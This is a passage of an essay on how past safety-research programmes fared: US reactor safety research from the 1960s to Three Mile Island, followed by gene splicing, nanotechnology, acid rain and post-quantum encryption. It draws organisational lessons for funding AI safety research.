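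Alarming figures would help the coal lobby and other opponents of the AEC, but reassuring ones would remove the reason for extending Price-Anderson. John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, wanted to publish. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as acceptable for city dwellers but "not small enough for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume". The commissioners instead sent Congress a two-page letter in June 1965, in which they acknowledged that damage could be substantially greater than estimated in 1957 but gave no numbers. Palfrey went along, and later told an inquirer that no new report existed. Walker judges that the suppression did little harm to science, since the update contained no major new method or finding. But the AEC lost a good deal of trust over it when the threat of a lawsuit forced it to release the drafts in 1973.

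### The decision to stop studying molten cores

SPERT had shown how a chain reaction stops, but a reactor keeps producing heat afterwards because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying. This decay heat is at first a few per cent of full power. In a loss-of-coolant accident, where a pipe breaks and the water escapes, it is enough to melt the fuel. For years, engineers relied on the containment, a shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, to trap whatever came out.

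In the summer of 1966 the Advisory Committee lost that confidence while reviewing two large proposed plants, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. Manufacturers had enlarged the reactors without enlarging the containments in proportion. A molten core might burn through the steel reactor vessel and then the concrete floor, which engineers jokingly called the China syndrome. It could also burst the building with steam or a chemical explosion.

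The committee drafted a letter calling for designers, within two years, to find ways for a plant to survive a melted core and to improve the reliability of emergency cooling, the backup system that floods a dry core with water. The commissioners feared the effect on public opinion, so they asked the committee to hold the letter back and offered a task force instead. William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force, and six of the other eleven members came from industry.

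In its October 1967 report, the task force conceded that nobody could be sure a containment would hold after a meltdown. But it judged existing emergency cooling good enough to prevent one, and recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could withstand molten fuel. In response, the AEC shifted its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling.

There was a sensible case for putting research on emergency cooling ahead of research on meltdowns. Every new plant depended on emergency cooling, nobody had tested it in a realistic accident, and if it worked, the core would not melt. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, sided with those who thought it wasteful to study the progress of an accident that good engineering would prevent. An industry group declared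 that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

Clifford Beck, the regulators' senior technical official, objected when General Electric proposed relaxing containment rules in return for better cooling. He wanted "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective" because, if public safety rested on one system and it failed, nobody would know what would happen next. The AEC mostly funded one of the two kinds of research the committee had requested.

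### The test reactor that came late

The project harmed most was the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, or LOFT. Phillips Petroleum, which ran the Idaho site for the AEC, began the $19.4 million project in 1963. It planned to build a 50-megawatt reactor inside a containment, fill it with instruments, cut off the coolant and watch the core melt. After 1967 the purpose changed to testing whether emergency cooling would protect the core, so the engineers had to redesign the plant.

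| Date of plan | Main test with a nuclear core | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | Let the core melt | Winter 1968 |
| July 1965 | Let the core melt | April 1969 |
| September 1967 | Try to save the core with emergency cooling | 1971–72 |
| Early 1970 | Try to save the core with emergency cooling | Late 1974 |
| What happened | Emergency cooling test | December 1978 |

The redesign explains only part of the delay. Shaw also required LOFT to meet quality standards as strict as a commercial plant's. Phillips objected that this made little sense for a reactor built to have an accident, and suppliers refused to bid on one of the pumps. Shaw replied that a faulty part could ruin the experiment. He also accused Phillips of poor management, with some justification. Construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970.

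Shaw also controlled the research budget. The regulators needed research results to judge licence applications but had no research money of their own, and the Advisory Committee could only make recommendations. Shaw's superiors and his allies in Congress wanted a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. Spending on the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while breeder safety took a growing share. The government's budget office asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe. The manufacturers argued that their designs were safe enough without more research, and that whoever raised safety questions should pay for the work needed to answer them.

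### The cooling tests and the hearings of 1972

While LOFT was delayed, researchers in Idaho ran small supporting tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. In November and December 1970 they let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90% of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

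The rig was a poor copy of a power station because it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so the water had fewer ways around the break. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the computer models used to approve real plants. Oak Ridge found a second problem in the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers thought it would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C), but in the tests it became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

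Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's review of the problem, learned that the test rig was already in pieces and that there was no money to rebuild it. Eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet until the *Washington Post* published them in May 1971. Within weeks, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that limited the cladding temperature in an accident to 2,300°F.

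The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critical researchers, attacked the rules, and in January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings on them. The hearings took up 125 days and continued into 1973. Several of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted the models, and opponents accused the agency of stifling a dissenting witness. The final rules lowered the limit to 2,200°F. In 1973 the AEC took safety research away from Shaw's division. Congress abolished the agency the next year and gave its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its own research office.

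The tests improved the rules despite their tiny scale and small budget, but only after the AEC had approved dozens of plants. The pressure to change the rules came largely from the press and the agency's opponents.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC still wanted a number that would supersede WASH-740, so in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a major accident was. Operating records could never settle the question, so Rasmussen proposed to calculate the likelihood from the failure rates of parts.

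His main tool was the fault tree, which Bell Labs had devised for missiles in 1962. An analyst starts with a failure, such as "no emergency water reaches the core", and works backwards through everything that could cause it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the water must pass through a valve that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and that either of two pumps can supply it, each failing once in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 times. Including valve failures, no water reaches the core about 11 times in 10,000. If a pipe break requires this water once in 1,000 years, the core will go without it about once in 900,000 years.

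The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. If one pump failure in 20 comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, the pair fails about six times as often as it would if all failures were independent. General Electric once put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called this "nonsense". Other experts estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

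Nearly 60 people worked on the study, which appeared as a draft in 1974 and in final form as the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Wellock reports that Rasmussen had expected to confirm the earlier estimate of one in a million. Instead, the fault trees gave an overall accident probability of about one in 17,000 per reactor-year. Small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a big pipe, around which the AEC had built its research and rules.

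Those findings received less attention than the summary, which compared reactors with other hazards. According to NRC figures, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. Critics objected that this compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with highly uncertain estimates of reactor risk. They also found gaps in the data, faulty calculations and too little outside review. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for parts of the study, including the summary.

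### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and water leaked slowly out of the reactor. Emergency cooling started automatically. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they turned the cooling down, and about half the core melted.

The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, a kind the *Reactor Safety Study* had ranked high. It supported the study's list of causes much more than its probability estimate. American power reactors had run for well under 1,000 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate of one accident per 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of having had one was below 6%. The estimate may therefore have been too low, though it had seemed shockingly high.

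LOFT ran its first cooling test with a nuclear core less than four months before the accident. The fuel stayed cooler than the models predicted. After 15 years, the question the AEC had prioritised had a reassuring answer, but the accident had a different cause.

Learning from failure had not worked either. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, which counts against Wildavsky's hope that small errors will teach people to avoid large ones.

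The containment held at Three Mile Island, and little radioactivity escaped. But the hot fuel cladding reacted with steam and gave off hydrogen. The cooling rules allowed for 1% of the cladding to react, and nearly half of it did. For several days officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and well over 100,000 people left the area. The vessel contained too little oxygen for an explosion. Better knowledge of damaged cores would have spared people much of that fear, even if it had not prevented the accident.

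The NRC now paid for the research that its predecessor had dropped. Tests at LOFT turned to small leaks. Between 1982 and 1985, researchers at another Idaho reactor, the Power Burst Facility, deliberately overheated bundles of fuel until the bundles were severely damaged. Other laboratories studied hydrogen, steam explosions and how molten fuel erodes concrete, and the regulators later drew up ranking tables to decide which of these processes most needed study. LOFT's final test, in July 1985, melted fuel, the purpose Phillips had planned the reactor for in 1963. Meanwhile, the Three Mile Island accident served as a large-scale experiment. Engineers with remote cameras found that some 20 tonnes of molten material had reached the bottom of the reactor vessel without breaking through.

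### Which questions got answers

Before the commercial plants opened, researchers had established how water reactors behave in a power surge. They also responded promptly to the risk that a reactor vessel might burst. The Advisory Committee raised this risk in November 1965, which annoyed manufacturers. One asked, "Is this just thinking up things to protect against?" By August 1967 the regulators had issued detailed criteria for making and inspecting vessels, and within another year the committee saw substantial progress. In both cases, regulators could turn the answer directly into a licence condition.

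In the same letter, the committee also asked for designs that would limit the damage if a vessel did burst, but this work made much less progress. Like the work on molten cores, it would have meant changing the plants, and it rested on the unwelcome assumption that the first safeguard had failed. Research on human error had no strong sponsor, perhaps because the programme focused mainly on the big pipe break, which happens too fast for operators to affect the outcome.

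The original LOFT would probably not have prevented Three Mile Island. It was planned to test an 18-inch pipe break and did not cover the control-room confusion that made the accident so serious. In the 1960s, some members of the Advisory Committee doubted that tests on one small reactor would reveal much about large ones. More funding for the existing plan would have produced earlier knowledge of molten fuel and hydrogen. But identifying small leaks as a risk required someone to ask what else could go wrong, and Rasmussen's team did that only in the 1970s.

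### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties or international agencies, and a newer group covers domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes very fast, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still provide useful concepts, show which failed methods to avoid, and make it possible to discuss bold proposals.

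The differences between nuclear energy and AI matter more for a research plan than for a warning. Reactor engineers knew the relevant physics, so Untermyer could make a prediction from the behaviour of neutrons and then test it. AI developers have no theory for predicting from a system's training what it will do in a new situation. Even with known physics, though, the models got the 1970 cooling tests wrong, because many familiar processes involving water, steam and hot metal interacted at once.

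Only four companies made nearly all of America's power reactors, so regulators could meet them in one room, but the companies could also jointly resist research they disliked. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied, and anyone who obtains its files can run and alter it. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling advanced computer chips, as governments control uranium.

The AEC could also refuse a licence. Because the plants needed approval, the Advisory Committee was able to win better emergency cooling at Dresden III and Indian Point II. Many of the works on domestic regulation propose an outside body with similar powers over AI. But a licensing body doesn't guarantee that the research gets done. The AEC kept issuing permits while LOFT was unfinished, and each permit became an argument that the research was unnecessary.

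Destructive testing looks easier with AI than with reactors. Developers can copy a model and provoke it to misbehave a thousand times for less than the cost of one BORAX experiment. But they can't easily stage the full accident, in which a model works for months among real people and other systems. The Idaho researchers had the same difficulty with their nine-inch core. A test on a small or isolated system can reveal a problem, as theirs did, but passing one is much weaker evidence that a large system is safe.

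Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which safety investments increase the danger by encouraging faster deployment. The AEC nearly followed this pattern in 1965, when its commissioners wanted safety research mainly to justify building reactors in cities and the regulators had to resist them.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that early nuclear reactors had inherent weaknesses, which engineers covered with added safety devices. In their account, Chernobyl showed that such devices can fail and prompted research on reactors that are safe by design. They compare the reliance on added devices to the current practice of training an AI model first and aligning it afterwards, and propose putting human values into the training text from the start.

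The American record only partly supports Aydin and colleagues. Untermyer was looking for inherent safety in 1953, well before any disaster, and found it. But his reactor still exploded when his team pushed it far enough, and its natural shutdown did not remove decay heat. The built-in property prevented one kind of accident but not the others. Aydin and colleagues allow for such limits by describing their method as a possible extra layer of protection. They have not tested it, and a nuclear precedent can't show that it would work on a language model.

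All these comparisons rest on a single history, so nobody can test whether a better-funded LOFT would have changed the outcome. The organizational lesson, which involves no physics, transfers most easily to AI. For years, the man with the power to commission the safety research had another project to build, and the people who needed the answers could not commission it themselves. An AI company that funds its safety research from the budget for its next model is in much the same position.

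## Gene splicing, nanotechnology, acid rain and encryption

As with reactor safety, researchers in four other fields planned work on a danger before they knew its full extent, with very different results. Geneticists settled their main worry within a few years and relaxed their rules. Nanotechnology researchers proposed a set of deadlines in 2006, and the US government missed the earliest. American acid rain researchers delivered their final report after Congress had passed the key bills. Cryptographers spent decades preparing for quantum computers and had replacements ready when AI systems found weaknesses in codes now in use.

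### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to multiply the hybrid inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, colleagues led by Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected, because SV40 causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous. If the altered bacteria escaped, they might carry cancer genes from one person's gut to another's. Berg put the experiment off.

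In July 1974 Berg and other members of a National Academy of Sciences committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Under the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, researchers would match the containment to the estimated risk, starting strictly and relaxing as they learned more. The four levels of containment ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The participants ruled out some experiments for the time being, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

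The participants also wrote a short research agenda. Little was certain about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals or people. The participants noticed that the molecular biologists who made such bacteria did not normally do experiments on infection or ecology, so the work would need specialists who did. They also wanted bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, as a safeguard.

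The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these proposals into rules for its grant holders in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how researchers weakened *E. coli* by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They had to show the NIH how poorly a new strain survived before they could use it as a safeguard.

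The main answer came in June 1977, when experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH also tested something close to Pollack's original fear. Time's *Doomsday* described a sealed trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds, where "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses were about to begin. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*. They reported in 1979 that mice fed the live bacteria did not become infected.

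In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment level required for most experiments and exempted some. It then revised the rules about every three months. Its formal plan for risk research appeared only in 1979, too late to guide the main decision. The few paragraphs from Asilomar had therefore served as the roadmap.

By 1983, Talbot reported, thousands of laboratories had made millions of altered clones without any demonstrated harm. This record held while the NIH dropped its requirements for one class of experiment after another, which suggests that most of the feared danger never existed, not just that strict rules had contained it. If so, the alarm was false, but the precautions were a fairly small burden. They consisted of a partial pause of seven months and a few years of extra equipment and paperwork, and the geneticists had built in a way to undo them.

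The rules bound only institutions that took federal money, and companies could comply voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The Asilomar statement covered accidents but not weapons. Some of the public also wanted a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a board that included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board let the work continue with a few extra restrictions.

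### Nanotechnology

Engineers value nanomaterials, which have structures not much bigger than atoms, because they behave differently from the same substance in bulk, but they might also be harmful in different ways. Regulators mostly judge a substance by its chemistry, whereas the danger of a tiny particle may depend on its size and shape. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) illustrated this for Congress with a skillet and a knife, which are both mostly iron but injure people in different ways. The most worrying precedent was asbestos. Its long, thin fibres cause cancer when people inhale them, and carbon nanotubes can have much the same shape.

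In November 2006, Andrew Maynard, then chief science adviser to a nanotechnology project at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, and 13 co-authors set out five challenges in *Nature*.

| Challenge | Target |
|---|---|
| Instruments to measure exposure in air and water | 2009 to 2016 |
| Methods to test toxicity | 2011 to 2021 |
| Models to predict effects on health and the environment | 2016 |
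| Ways to assess a product from manufacture to disposal | 2011 |
| Strategic research programmes | 2007 |

Some of the targets were specific enough for anyone to check. For example, workers were to have a cheap, wearable air sampler within three years, and researchers were to establish within five years whether fibre-shaped particles threatened the lungs.

US agencies published their own list of 75 research needs the same year and later turned it into a strategy, released in 2008. The National Academies reviewed the strategy and concluded in 2009 that the document "does not describe a strategy for nano-risk research". By then the US, which had the largest programme, was two years late in meeting the fifth challenge.

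The agencies and their critics disagreed about how much research was under way. Maynard counted about $13 million of highly relevant American work in 2006, roughly 1% of federal spending on nanotechnology research, while the agencies had claimed about five times as much. Maynard wanted at least $50 million a year for work on specific questions that regulators and companies needed to answer.

Funding then increased. The National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012) puts federal spending on the subject at $34.8 million in 2005 and the president's request for 2012 at $123.5 million. Scientists published 179 papers on it in 2005 and 791 in 2009. Yet the council's committee found that regulators and consumers still lacked the information they needed. Researchers kept studying simple materials such as metal oxides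 while developers moved on to complicated ones. Other groups kept listing what needed study, with a British review identifying 71 gaps in 2009 and a series of international workshops ranking 46 needs. The committee thought experts had long known the important short-term questions, but that research had not been organised to answer them in time.

Researchers did answer one narrow question on schedule, which was whether carbon nanotubes can act like asbestos in the body. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and their colleagues, including Maynard, reported in *Nature Nanotechnology* that long nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into the abdomens of mice, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a limit of one microgram of carbon nanotubes and nanofibres per cubic metre of workplace air. The researchers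 could use a test that others had developed for asbestos, and a workplace agency had an obvious use for the result. It is too early to tell whether the limit has saved anyone, because asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear.

Maynard and Robert Aitken, another of the original authors, reviewed the five challenges after ten years. According to the Institute of Occupational Medicine's *‘Safe handling of nanotechnology’ ten years on* (2016), they found substantial progress in some areas and critical shortfalls in others. They thought the goals were as relevant as in 2006 if widened beyond nanomaterials to other substances in the environment. This may mean that the original questions were lasting ones, or that too few people had worked on them. Both men were reviewing challenges they had helped set. Maynard had also served on the 2012 committee, so one closely involved person supplied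 much of the evidence about how this roadmap fared.

### Acid rain

Power stations and vehicles release sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which can travel hundreds of miles before they fall as acid. By the late 1970s scientists had linked acid rain to the loss of fish from lakes in North America and Scandinavia, and they later suspected it of harming forests, crops and human health. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program to study the causes and effects for ten years and recommend what to do. Its work on lakes was reactive research, since fish had already died, but its work on forests and crops was closer to advance research because the harm to them was still largely conjecture.

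Riordan, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official who managed part of the programme, explains in *Acid Deposition* why research was chosen over controls. By 1982 Congress was deadlocked. Members from the north-east wanted cuts in sulphur emissions. Members from midwestern coal states replied that the cuts could cost $4 billion a year for up to 20 years, and that nobody knew how many lakes were acidic or how many more would become so. President Reagan and his allies decided to invest in research, assuming that it could close many of the gaps in knowledge within the ten years and that widespread new damage was unlikely in the meantime. Supporters of controls accepted this on condition that their opponents explained why each gap mattered to policy and that the money arrived.

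Annual spending on acid rain research rose from about $17 million to more than $85 million within five years, and estimates of the ten-year total range from $500 million to $570 million. Even the highest estimate is less than the cost of two months of emission controls, at $4 billion a year. That is a good reason to study the problem first, provided that the results arrive before the decision and that the delay does not cause serious damage.

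The programme's leaders planned to publish assessments for policymakers in 1985, 1987 and 1989. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the first had not appeared by April 1987, although the programme had spent $6.7 million on assessments. A new director of research was rewriting it. The programme had also cut back its economic studies, although the law required them. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) adds that managers disbanded the group responsible for assessments and spent the money on natural science instead. The second and third assessments never appeared.

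The programme's first report came out in September 1987 and did a good deal of harm to its reputation. The scientific chapters were sound, but the summary made the problem seem small, partly because it counted a lake as damaged only below pH 5. Lower pH numbers are more acidic, and each whole unit is a tenfold change. In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, the Canadian ecologist Schindler (1992) objected that damage to living things begins below pH 6. He had seen an experimental lake fall from pH 6.5 to 5.05, a change that he expected to eliminate about a third of its species. The lake would still have counted as undamaged under the summary's threshold. J. Laurence Kulp, the research director, resigned soon after the report came out.

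The final report was much better. It accepted the threshold of 6, concluded that acid rain had caused 75% of the acidic streams and 47% of the acidic lakes in the eastern United States, and predicted that lakes would recover fairly quickly if sulphur emissions fell. It also ruled out some fears, and Reason's *No Pap* (1990) emphasised that only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic and that researchers had found no evidence of harm to crops. Both sides welcomed the findings. The Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* reported that the coal industry took them as proof that there was time for cheaper measures, while an EPA official took them as proof that sulphur emissions caused environmental damage.

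Levin (1992), in *Orchestrating Environmental Research and Assessment*, reports that Congress passed the key bills before the programme's final reports came out. A congressional staff member called the last assessment "totally irrelevant" to the 1990 law. Milton Russell, who had chaired the programme's oversight board, judged in *NAPAP* that the programme was a long-term scientific success but that its influence on the law was "virtually nil". Even a punctual report might not have helped much, because *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, finds gaps in the costs and benefits that mattered most to policy.

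Schindler's more serious charge was that officials used the slogan "not enough is known" both to justify lavish research funding and to delay any control of sulphur. He was not neutral, since the programme had turned down a proposal for American scientists to join his own experiments. But Riordan, who was on the other side of the US–Canadian negotiations, also says the administration chose research instead of new controls. It is harder to show that the programme caused the delay, because the coal states and the president opposed controls before its budget grew. They might have blocked controls for just as long without the programme, though it gave them a respectable reason to wait.

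The programme also has defenders. Johnson, in *Confronting Acid Rain*, presents it as a model of scientists and government working together to produce fair rules. Anthony Janetos, who managed research for the EPA in the 1980s, answers both yes and no to whether the investment was worth it in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*. He credits the programme with showing how far the damage extended. The 1990 law also uses the programme's emissions inventory to define how much each power station released in 1985, so "virtually nil" is a little harsh. Researchers did more to help Congress design the cuts than to help it decide whether to make them.

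Janetos mainly criticizes the order of the work. The planners studied the pollution in the order it traveled, from chimney to cloud to lake, and spent most of the early money on the atmosphere. But the public cared about lakes and forests, and ecological experiments take longer than atmospheric ones because trees and fish respond slowly. The planners should have started the slowest studies first, or at least at the same time as the others. This is another case of serial depth, made worse by leaving the longest stage until last.

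Emissions fell further than the law required, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. But lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected, and the National Science and Technology Council judged in its *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* (2011) that the cuts were not enough for the most sensitive areas to recover fully.

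Pielke and Betsill contrast this with the response to ozone depletion. In 1977 Congress required the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that could reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health or welfare. In 1980 the agency acknowledged that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators, posed such a danger, but it did little about them under Reagan. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1984, and the settlement committed the agency to support the international talks that led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Scientific uncertainty made delay harder, because the agency would have needed evidence of safety to withdraw its 1980 finding. Pielke and Betsill concede that ozone was also an easier problem, with only a few large producers and effective substitutes. Still, nobody used the acid rain law to force action in this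 way.

### Encryption

Secure connections on the internet usually begin with public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. RSA, one of the oldest such systems, is safe only as long as nobody can find the prime factors of very large numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large enough quantum computer could find them quickly.

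His method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it takes successive powers of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers require an extra step, and some starting numbers fail, but the principle is the same. Finding the period is the hard part. For a number of several hundred digits, this is hopeless on an ordinary computer with published methods but fast on a quantum computer.

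Cryptographers therefore knew exactly what the dangerous machine would do decades before anyone could build it. LeCun's turbojet objection has little force here, because the attack follows from the mathematics, not the details of the machine. They also had a reason not to wait, since someone can record encrypted messages today and read them when a quantum computer becomes available. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compared the time until such a machine exists with the time needed to change systems plus the time secrets must last. If the change takes 10 years and secrets must last another 10, a machine that arrives in 15 years will expose five years' worth of them.

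In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for replacements for cryptography that quantum computers could break. It published the 69 proposals it accepted and invited everyone to attack them. In 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour on one processor core. Both schemes had survived years of examination, so their failure showed the value of inviting attacks. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, 30 years after Shor's discovery and before anyone had demonstrated a quantum computer large enough to threaten real keys.

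*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that the two AI companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA used in online finance.

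Work on defending against quantum computers had thus produced a replacement that was useful against a different threat. This was partly luck, but the planners had made it more likely by looking for systems with a different mathematical foundation, which would survive if factoring became easy. Such a system is useful no matter how someone breaks the old one. This is the best example in these histories of Ord's advice to build resources that help against many forms of a threat.

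The replacement encryption protects only those who have installed it. More than two years after NIST published the standards, Anthropic and OpenAI had not finished switching to it. They then announced that they would move the switch up to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

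Other results that Anthropic published on 30 November give further reason for caution. Two of the three standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain related problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than the exponential time designers rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break either standard. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Three other papers that Anthropic released with the attack support the security of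 some lattice systems.

NIST had prepared for the possibility that lattice-based schemes would fail. Its third standard, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme that does not use lattices, and in 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. If lattice-based schemes do fail, NIST will not have to start over, although everyone who has just changed systems may have to change again.

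### When a plan gets used

| | Gene splicing | Nanotechnology | Acid rain | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Bacteria that spread cancer or other diseases | Illness from tiny particles | Dead lakes, forests and crops | Quantum computers that break public-key codes |
| Research planned | Survival and infectivity of altered bacteria; weakened strains | Five dated challenges; 75 federal research needs | Causes, extent and cost of the damage | An open contest to find replacements |
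| Main finding | The standard laboratory strain is harmless | Long nanotubes can act like asbestos in mice; much else is unsettled | Real damage to lakes and some forests, none found to crops | Some candidates withstood attack and others failed |
| Arrival | 1977 to 1979 | 2008 for nanotubes; other work unfinished in 2016 | 1990, after the key votes | 2024, before a large quantum computer |
| Effect | Looser rules from 1978 | A recommended workplace limit in 2013 | Some influence on the law's details, little on the decision | Standards available in 2026, adoption incomplete |

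These four cases cannot give a success rate because they were chosen for being famous and well documented, and a plan that everybody ignored seldom leaves much of a record. They also differ in so many ways that any explanation of their results is partly a guess.

The four programs differed most clearly in who would use the research. The NIH wrote the gene-splicing rules and could relax them as soon as the evidence satisfied it, and NIST could turn a successful encryption design into a standard. In nanotechnology, 18 agencies shared a strategy, but nobody was in charge of it. The acid rain researchers worked for federal agencies, while Congress made the decision on its own timetable. As with the reactor tests in Idaho, the research was most useful when it went straight to a body that could turn it into rules.

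It also mattered how specific the question was. Researchers can test whether a mouse catches polyoma from a bacterium, whether a nanotube inflames tissue as asbestos does, or whether anyone can break a proposed code. By contrast, "Models for predicting the potential impact of engineered nanomaterials" covers a whole field of science, even though it was given a deadline. Broad questions may be just as important, but a funder can support work on them for ten years without getting a usable result.

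Only the geneticists combined research with restraint from the beginning. They postponed the riskiest experiments while they studied the dangers, so a late finding would have prolonged the delay without causing deaths. By contrast, acid rain kept falling on lakes throughout the ten years of study. A plan without interim protection needs a deadline that its managers will keep, and preferably a rule like the one for ozone, which sets out in advance what officials must do if the research confirms the danger.

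## How the research priorities are chosen

There are always more research questions than anyone will pay to answer, so a roadmap needs a method for choosing among them. Reviewers could not tell how the US agencies that planned nanotechnology research had chosen their priorities. Nuclear regulators follow a written procedure. AI researchers have mostly asked experts for scores, and some risk analysts start from an accident and work back to the research that might prevent it.

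### Ranking tables

The nuclear procedure is the phenomena identification and ranking table. A phenomenon here is any process that could affect how an accident unfolds, such as fuel breaking into fragments. The NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* sets out the steps. The regulator first defines a technical issue and the decision it wants to make. A contractor, often a national laboratory, reviews what is already known. A panel of experts then lists the phenomena that might occur and rates each one for its importance to safety and for how well it is understood. Phenomena that are important and poorly understood need research.

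The panels are small. For example, seven fire scientists produced the NRC's table on modelling fires in nuclear plants. Panels can also assess a machine before it is finished. Ball and Fisher describe panels that rated a gas-cooled reactor at the conceptual stage in five areas, including accidents and graphite.

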